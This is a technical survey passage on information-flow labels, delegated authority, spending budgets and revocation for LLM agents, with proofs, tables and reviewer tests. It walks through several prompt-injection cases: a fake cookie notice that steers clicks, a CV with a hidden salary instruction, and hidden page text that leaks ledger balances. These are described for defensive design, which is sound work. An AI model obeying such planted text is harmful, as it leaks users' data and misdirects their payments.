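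**CaMeL-NOVA** extends the approach to agents that operate a computer through its screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner prepare for many possible screens, which took about 40 branches per plan, compared with four for CaMeL on AgentDojo. The agents kept at most 57% of frontier models' performance on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks. A fake cookie notice in an advertisement could still steer the agent into making one of its planned clicks. Labels are little help against this because the same click might close a notice or open a malicious site, so there is no fixed destination to compare them with.

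GPT-5.5 resisted all of AgentDojo's attacks with no defence, so they are now a weak test of the newest models. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this result doesn't show immunity, because adaptive attackers in a large public competition succeeded against every frontier model tested. Flow control protects the plan even when an attack would have fooled the model. It also reduces the number of tasks agents complete, and this loss has shrunk as models improved but is still substantial.

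### Why labels only rise

The main cost of flow control comes from the join. If the context has label ℓ and the agent reads data with label d, the new label is ℓ ∨ d, which is never below ℓ. Let A(ℓ) be the set of calls that the policy allows at label ℓ. Since a higher label never satisfies a policy that a lower one fails,

if ℓ ≤ ℓ′, then A(ℓ′) ⊆ A(ℓ).

The set of calls the agent can make therefore shrinks as it reads, even though its permission set stays the same. Researchers call this *label creep*. It is worse for language models than for ordinary programs, whose code shows which inputs affect which outputs. Any word a model reads might affect any word it writes, so a conservative system has to join the labels of everything the model has read.

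In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated how much the arrangement of agents can slow this down. They generated tasks with up to 20 dependent tool calls, marked some calls as sensitive, and counted the share of calls that introduced a high label or ran under one. Agents retained every label they encountered.

With four sensitive calls among five agents, this share was about 5 percentage points higher when everything went through a central coordinator than when agents communicated directly. The coordinator picks up every label that passes through it. Giving the sensitive tools to a few agents helped. Using more agents also helped, but the number of connections to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents. No arrangement stopped the labels from spreading, and even the ideal one for each task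 left many calls under a high label. The simulation used no language models, and a policy wouldn't necessarily refuse a call under a high label, so the figures don't translate directly into failed tasks.

### Keeping the label down

Designers have four main ways to limit label creep:

| Method | Why the label stays low | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep data in variables | The planner never reads the data. | The plan can't depend on it. |
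| Ask a quarantined model | The planner sees only a short, typed answer. | An attacker may choose the answer. |
| Estimate which inputs mattered | The system drops labels of unused inputs. | The estimate can miss a real influence. |
| Approve a release | A person or rule changes the label. | The approval can be wrong. |

Costa and colleagues classify 47.5% of AgentDojo's workspace tasks, about 19% of its banking and Slack tasks, and none of its travel tasks as solvable with variables alone. A quarantined model can handle most of the rest, but more than 40% of banking and Slack tasks require the planner to choose its actions based on what it finds.

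A typed answer limits how much influence gets through each time, but twenty yes-or-no answers can carry twenty bits, enough to choose among a million options. A policy that accepts typed answers should therefore count them. Garby and colleagues add that an auditor can't tell from a single run whether a value that passed this way was harmless or a leak. FIDES's evaluation didn't use this feature.

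The third method, *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026), tries to replace the cautious join with a measurement. It slightly changes the internal representation of one part of the prompt and measures how far the model's output probabilities move. In the paper's example, a job applicant's CV contains a hidden instruction to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000. The instruction contributed an estimated 82 bits to the recommendation, compared with 27 from the employer's criteria, which suggests that untrusted text controlled the decision.

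Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sightline*, point out a flaw in this kind of measure. If the model gives its chosen word probability p, the measured influence includes the factor 1 − p, so it falls almost to zero when the model is nearly certain, even for the input that decided the answer. Such near-certainty is common. For one in five outputs of the open model Qwen3-8B, the chosen word had a probability above 99%.

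Sightline instead records the model's attention to each input, and learns from labelled examples when that attention indicates that the input influenced the output. Its designers can set the share of real influences it may miss. With that share set to 1%, it removed 44–66% of the unnecessary labels, meaning those from inputs that had no influence, across four models. Only 12–14% of inputs in the program code they studied had no influence, so this was roughly 5–9% of all labels. The gain may be larger for agents with a long history. In a test on an AgentDojo agent, Sightline removed about half of the unnecessary labels, and no attack got past its integrity policy.

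The 1% miss rate is an average over calls that resemble the examples used to set it, and an attacker can write text that doesn't resemble them. Even at that rate, an agent that makes 50 calls with one real influence each has about a 40% chance of at least one miss, if misses are independent. Costa and colleagues describe a safer variant, in which the system estimates which messages mattered and then generates the answer again from only those. A wrong estimate may spoil the answer, but the text of an omitted message can't directly influence it.

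### Approved release

Sometimes internal data has to be released, which requires *declassification*, or lowering its secrecy label. Raising the integrity label of data is called *endorsement*. Both move data against the order of the lattice.

Releases also break transitivity. In Sandhu's example, secret data may reach public files only through a program that sanitises it. If the lattice included the sanitising step as an ordinary flow, transitivity would allow all secret data to flow directly to public files. Public data may already flow to secret files, so by antisymmetry the two classes would be the same. A release therefore has to remain an exception outside the flow relation.

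These exceptions weaken the guarantee. Cecchetti, Myers and Arden (2017) note in *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* that a system that permits them no longer has noninterference. Checking each step separately is also no longer enough. Suppose one reviewer releases the total of all supplier balances, and another releases the total without Alice's. Each figure may be harmless alone, but subtracting the second from the first gives Alice's balance.

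A system can still restrict who may influence a release. *Robust declassification* requires that an attacker can't affect what is released or whether the release happens. The finance agent's mail rule does this by requiring the context to be trusted whenever internal data goes to someone who isn't a permitted reader.

Cecchetti and colleagues add a matching rule that a system shouldn't endorse information its supposed author couldn't have read. In their example, Alice and Bob submit sealed bids to an auctioneer, who endorses each bid as genuine. If Alice's bid arrives first in a sealed form that Bob can still compute with, Bob can submit "Alice's bid plus one" without seeing her bid. The label on Bob's bid shows that it may depend on a secret Bob can't read, so the auctioneer should refuse to endorse it.

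The same thing can happen to the finance agent. Suppose a quarantined model summarises a web page together with the ledger, and hidden text on the page makes it copy balances into the summary. The summary is (untrusted, internal). If a user endorses it without noticing the balances, the change in its integrity label makes it (trusted, internal), and the agent may mail the balances out. Endorsing the page before the model combines it with the ledger avoids this route, though whoever endorses it still has to notice the hidden text.

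Current systems handle release differently. Prudentia offers endorsement but no declassification, because Kolluri and colleagues think that whether private data may be released depends too much on the situation, so users should approve each call. Zhang's Agent libOS allows each approved release only once, for a particular agent, recipient, message and version of the source data, but it can't control what the recipient does next. In LLMbda, endorsement is an explicit instruction that an auditor can find in the program. Garby and colleagues prove that endorsing data preserves the secrecy guarantee if the policy keeps secrecy and trust labels independent. The finance agent's mail rule doesn't keep them independent, because it accepts trusted status in place of secrecy clearance.

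### The Flow-Limited Authorization Model

DelegateGuard's capabilities and FIDES's labels are separate mechanisms, but a delegation can change what both should allow. The Flow-Limited Authorization Model (FLAM) uses one set of elements to describe both authority and information flow. Each element is both a *principal* (a person, program or group with authority) and a label for data.

Like Ren, Acay and Myers's paired labels, the elements have two orders, and ∧ and ∨ again stand for combined authority and shared authority. In the authority order, p ≥ q means that p may act for q. According to *A Calculus for Flow-Limited Authorization* (2021), the principals form a complete distributive lattice under this order. Each principal also has two parts:

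- p^→ is the authority to decide where p's secrets may go.
- p^← is the authority to decide what may influence information that p trusts.

Writing ⊑ for "may flow to", the second order follows from the first:

p ⊑ q exactly when q^→ ≥ p^→ and p^← ≥ q^←.

Data may flow to a label with at least as much secrecy and no more integrity. Cecchetti and colleagues picture the authority and flow lattices at right angles. Adding secrecy moves a label up in both lattices, but adding integrity moves it up in authority and down in flow.

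A delegation changes where data may go, because the acts-for order (≥) defines the flow order (⊑). Let F be the finance department and G an agent. If F lets G act for it, then G ≥ F, so F^→ ⊑ G^→ and F's secrets may flow to G. Data that G has influenced may also flow to places that require F's integrity. An administrator who considered only the permissions might not expect either effect.

The model also explains the refusal in the finance agent's run. To declassify finance's secrets, a context needs finance's integrity, F^←. After the agent reads a page written by an outsider, V, either party could have influenced what it does next, so its integrity is only F^← ∨ V^←. This acts for F^← only if V^← does, which would mean that finance trusts the outsider as much as itself.

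However, FLAM's authority relation is coarse. *First-Order Logic for Flow-Limited Authorization* (2020) points out that FLAM can directly state only that one principal trusts another, so it can't directly express "this agent may read the ledger but may not send mail". FLAM also guarantees *robust authorization* instead of noninterference. An agent system would still need permission sets for individual tools and, to match DelegateGuard, a record of which delegations are still active. Wei and Xiong compared 55 recent systems with a model that covers grants, plans, delegation, data flow and changing state, and found that none covers all five.

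## Spending limits, expiry and other permissions that change with use

According to Wei and Xiong, very little work has addressed changing state, one of the five parts of that model. Reading the ledger doesn't use up the permission to read it, so an agent's permission set is the same after the call as before. Budgets and single-use approvals change with use. A $30 payment from a $50 budget leaves $20, and an approval for one payment is no longer valid after that payment.

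### Why budgets add

Suppose two finance agents may each spend $50. Dollar amounts form a lattice in which the meet of two amounts is the lower and the join is the higher. The join of the two budgets is therefore $50, but together the agents can spend $100. The operation that gives the right total is addition. It is commutative and associative, but not idempotent:

50 ∨ 50 = 50

50 + 50 = 100.

Merging a permission set with itself changes nothing. A program that accidentally adds the same budget twice doubles it.

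Attenuation also needs a stronger condition, because a planner with $50 could otherwise give $50 to each of two sub-agents. Their budgets must total at most $50, and the planner's own budget must fall by the amount it gives away. *Concordat* (2026) describes agent-coordination software that splits budgets this way. Version 0.0.3 accepted negative amounts, so a planner with $50 could give a sub-agent −$20 and end up with $70. The next version fixed this.

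When several limits apply to the same money, taking the minimum is still correct. If the user caps an account at $50 and the company caps it at $30, the agent may spend $30. A designer therefore has to know whether two limits apply to the same pool of money before combining them.

*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives every unit of a budget its own identity. A $50 budget becomes a set of 50 numbered dollars. The union of that set with itself still has 50 members, while the union of two separate $50 budgets has 100. The system merges budgets only if they share no dollars.

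Merging two budgets adds their amounts but can tighten the conditions on spending. For example, merging $20 that an agent may pay only to Alice with $30 that it may pay to any supplier can give $50 that it may pay only to Alice. The merged conditions must be at least as strict as both originals, but Zhu and Wang don't assume that a least strict set of such conditions exists, so this part of the design doesn't need a lattice.

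### One ledger that reserves before spending

Two agents can overspend a shared budget even if its dollars are numbered. Suppose the limit is $50 and each agent records a $30 payment. Each record is within the limit, but their union is not. The same is true of safe permission sets, since every subset of a safe set is safe but the union of two safe sets may not be. *Global Coherence* (2026) proves that agents can't protect a shared budget if each checks only its own spending.

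The usual solution is a budget ledger that all the agents share:

1. Before a purchase, the ledger checks whether its maximum cost fits within what remains, and reserves that amount.
2. The agent makes the purchase.
3. The ledger records the actual cost and releases the rest of the reservation.

The check and the reservation in step 1 must be *atomic*, meaning that no other request can come between them. Zhang's Agent libOS also offers a preliminary check that rejects calls that would exceed the remaining budget. This check reserves nothing, so another agent can still take the money before a call that passed.

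*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases of agents overrunning their budgets and tests one common cause, parallel sub-agents that share a counter. In each trial, three sub-agents called a language model at once. Each call used 23 units, and the systems with reservations set aside 31.

| Budget handling | Total budget | Calls allowed, out of 3 | Trials over budget, out of 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
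| Shared counter without a lock | 60 | 3 | 30 |
| Shared counter with atomic reservation | 60 | 1 | 0 |
| Separate budgets of 20 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Separate budgets of 33 | 100 | 3 | 0 |

Without a lock, all three sub-agents checked the counter before any of them recorded a cost, and they spent 69 units. The trials were nearly identical, so they show how this can happen but not how often it does in practice.

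Reservations also tie up money. In the third row, the sub-agents spent nothing because the 31-unit reservation exceeded each one's budget of 20. Khan's default estimator reserved four to six times the actual cost. Counting tokens exactly brought the reservation close to the actual cost but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds per call. With reasoning models, spending can still exceed the limit, because providers also bill for hidden reasoning that the output limit doesn't cap.

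Unlike a shared ledger, separate budgets let sub-agents keep spending when they are disconnected. Zhu and Wang prove that any system that lets two disconnected agents both spend the same unallocated dollar risks an overrun.

The bookkeeping can be fast. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) measured 2.6 microseconds for a typical reservation and confirmation. Its ledger ran in memory on one machine and couldn't recover from a crash, so a ledger shared between companies would be much slower.

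### Wei and Xiong's budget theorem

**Theorem.** If agents reserve atomically against a task budget B, their committed spending never exceeds B, however many sub-agents they start and however often they retry.

*Proof.* Let R be the total reserved for unfinished purchases and C the total committed. We show that R + C ≤ B at all times. Both totals start at zero. The ledger accepts a new reservation of x only if R + C + x ≤ B, and nothing can change R or C between the check and the reservation. Completing a purchase moves its amount from R to C, which leaves the sum unchanged. An *idempotency key*, an identifier that stays the same when an agent retries a purchase, ensures the ledger commits each purchase only once. Cancelling a purchase lowers R. So C ≤ R + C ≤ B.

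The proof depends on several conditions besides atomic reservation. The actual cost must not exceed the reservation, which Zhu and Wang state as a separate assumption. If the ledger is unreachable, the system must refuse to spend. The service must also honour the idempotency key or let the agent check the outcome of an earlier request.

The last condition matters because a cancelled purchase may still go through. Zhu and Wang give this example, in which two agents, A and B, share a limit of two purchases and may make one each:

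1. Agent B makes its purchase.
2. Agent A sends its order, but the reply gets lost.
3. After a timeout, the coordinator assumes that A's order failed and gives its allowance to B.
4. B makes a second purchase, and then A's original order completes.

The agents have made three purchases. A longer timeout wouldn't solve the problem, because the coordinator can't distinguish a failed order from a slow one. Zhu and Wang therefore keep the money charged until the service confirms the purchase or proves that it did not happen and never can. At every moment,

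available + in transit + reserved + uncertain + spent + written off = issued.

If nobody can determine the outcome, the system writes the money off, which wastes part of the budget but never exceeds it. Spending stayed within the budget in tests with crashes, lost replies and late completions. The tests also detected a deliberately faulty version that refunded the money after a timeout.

### A fresh budget for every task

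The theorem bounds spending only within a single task. Wei and Xiong point out that a user who splits a job into n tasks, each with a fresh budget B, can spend nB, so five tasks with $50 budgets allow $250 of spending. They propose a second budget for the user, Bₚ, that carries over between tasks. If every task must reserve its budget from Bₚ, the same proof shows that the user's total spending stays within Bₚ.

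Dakota, a payment service, lets agents spend under a *mandate* with set limits. According to its documentation, changing a limit used to require cancelling the mandate and creating another, which silently reset the agent's recorded spending to zero. Dakota now keeps the total when the limit changes, so an agent that has spent 9,000 of a 10,000 monthly limit has 11,000 left if the limit rises to 20,000.

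Scheduled payments also count against the budget before they go out, as Dakota explains. One cap can apply to each payee and another to the agent as a whole. The agent can then pay someone at most the lower of the two remaining amounts, which is their meet.

A spending limit that resets at a fixed time can also let an agent spend twice its budget in quick succession. With a limit of $50 a day, an agent could spend $50 just before midnight and another $50 just after. Applying the limit to spending over the previous 24 hours prevents this.

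According to *Payment Mandate*, part of the documentation for AP2, an open protocol for payments by agents, an amount range limits a single payment, while a budget limits the total when an agent uses a mandate repeatedly. A verifier can check the range from the payment alone but needs a running total to check the budget. The documentation defines the range's maximum as a whole number of cents, yet its example gives 100.50. A developer who copies the example could set a limit a hundred times too low or too high, depending on how the other software reads it.

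### Single-use approvals and retries

Suppose the finance director approves one payment to Alice, and two sub-agents receive copies of the approval:

1. The first sub-agent checks the approval and finds it unused.
2. The second does the same.
3. Both pay Alice.

To prevent this, the system has to check the approval and mark it as used in one atomic step. *AGENTCAP* issues payment tokens valid for one call, and its gateway checks how many calls remain. When an agent delegates a token, the child's call budget may not exceed the parent's, but the gateway still has to count all the children's calls together.

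AP2 has a similar problem with *open* mandates, which let an agent buy something later within limits the user has signed. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* forbids the shopping agent from presenting another open mandate until it receives a rejection for the previous one. The rule is meant to stop an agent from approving several purchases under one mandate. But the specification also treats agents as potential attackers, so it would be safer for the payment provider to keep its own record of used mandates.

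A retry can repeat a payment even when nobody is attacking the system. Suppose an agent pays Alice $30, the reply gets lost, and the agent tries again. Alice receives $60 unless both requests carry the same idempotency key, which lets the service recognise the second request as a retry and return the first result. These keys don't replace a budget, because two purchases with different keys can still spend the same $30. The service and the ledger must also use the same key, or one of them may treat a retry as a new purchase.

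Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, modelled four protocols and found 40 previously undocumented inconsistencies. Several involve retries:

- In one mode of the Machine Payments Protocol, the server records spending before it replies. If the reply gets lost, a retry can count the same request twice.
- In another mode, a payment can succeed while delivery fails. Starting again led to two payments in their test, while retrying with the original credential led to one.
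- The Agentic Commerce Protocol requires an idempotency key in its ordinary web interface but makes it optional over MCP.

These findings apply to the specifications, and a particular product may have extra checks. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026) describes the reverse problem in x402, a protocol that adds payments to web requests. The blockchain may accept a payment only once, but a server that keeps no record of used payments can release the purchased item several times for that one payment.

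### Expiry and revocation during a task

When several expiry times apply, the earliest wins, as in a delegation chain. The system still has to check the time whenever the agent acts, and decide what happens to work in progress:

1. At 14:59, a payment service accepts an order.
2. At 15:00, the agent's permission expires.
3. At 15:01, the payment completes.

Expiry at 15:00 doesn't undo the order, so the ledger must keep the money reserved. Expiry may also leave the task half finished, for instance if the agent can no longer write a note about the payment. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent complete its task, but that time is hard to estimate for open-ended work.

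An administrator can also revoke a permission early. In Wei and Xiong's design, this raises the version number of the grant, and the ledger refuses new reservations under the old version. An operation that the agent has already submitted may complete, fail or be cancelled, and a completed one may allow compensation, such as a refund. Revocation can't recall information:

1. At 10:05, the agent reads the ledger and mails a summary to Alice.
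2. At 10:10, an administrator revokes L and S.
3. At 10:11, the system refuses a second message.

Alice still has the summary, and the agent's session must keep its secrecy label.

Wei and Xiong require fresh human approval for effects that nobody can practically reverse, such as payments and disclosures. They class reading as easily reversible, which is doubtful for an agent, since revoking L doesn't remove what the agent has already read.

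### Rules that depend on earlier actions

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* gives the example of an agent that may send external mail until it reads confidential data. A policy engine that evaluates each request separately can't apply this rule unless another program supplies the session's history. The history can be a set of events that, like a session's label, only grows.

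Other rules grant permissions as the history grows. In AGENTCAP's banking policy, an agent must hold a token for reading the account balance before it can get one for sending money. A set of past events is enough to check a simple prerequisite, but not a rule that each payment needs its own approval. The sequences "approve, pay" and "approve, pay, pay" both produce the set {approve, pay}, but only the second breaks the rule.

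A rule that requires a new approval before each payment needs a *state machine*, a program that moves between defined states as events occur. An approval moves it from "not approved" to "approved", and a payment moves it back. It blocks all payments while it is in the "not approved" state.

AGENTCAP's trust scores also depend on the order of events. An agent starts with a score of 0.8. A suspicious action multiplies the score by 0.7, and a normal one raises it by 1% of the difference between the score and 1. A suspicious action followed by a normal one gives a score of 0.5644, while the opposite order gives 0.5614.

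| Rule or record | How two combine | Fits a lattice? | What else the system must track |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expiry times | earliest | yes | the current time |
| Limits on the same money | lowest | yes | spending and reservations so far |
| Separate budgets | sum | no | who holds each part |
| Revoked grants | union | yes, if revocation is permanent | the stage of each pending operation |
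| Events in a session | union | yes | order and number, if a rule depends on them |
| Completed purchases, listed by key | union | yes, but the total may exceed the limit | purchases with unknown outcomes |
| Single-use approvals | no copy adds a use | no, because using one removes it | whether someone has used it |
| Trust scores | depends on the order of events | no | the current score |

### Tests for a reviewer

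Wei and Xiong propose two measurements that most agent benchmarks omit. *Revocation latency* is the time between a revocation and the last action the system accepts under the old grant. *Retry safety* is the number of duplicate effects for each intended operation. A reviewer can use a test account to measure both, as well as the other failures described here.

| Test | Correct result |
| --- | --- |
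| With a $50 limit, have two sub-agents pay $30 each at the same moment. | Only one payment succeeds. |
| Let a payment complete, drop the reply and let the agent repeat the call. | There is one payment and one charge to the budget. |
| Delay a reply past the timeout, then try to spend the same money elsewhere. | The system refuses until it knows the first outcome. |
| Give two sub-agents copies of one single-use approval. | Only one can use it. |
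| Revoke the grant in mid-task, with one payment pending and another still to come. | The new payment fails, and the pending one stays charged until its outcome is known. |
| Split a job into five tasks, then cancel a budget and recreate it. | Total spending stays within the user's overall limit. |
| Disconnect the ledger. | Agents can spend only money already allocated to them. |
| Give a sub-agent a budget of −$20. | The system rejects the transfer. |
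| Have one sub-agent read the ledger and pass a summary to another that can send outside mail. | The system refuses to send the summary. |

The amounts in the first test matter because Khan's unlocked counter overspent only when the three calls together cost more than the budget. A test with smaller payments would have missed the fault.
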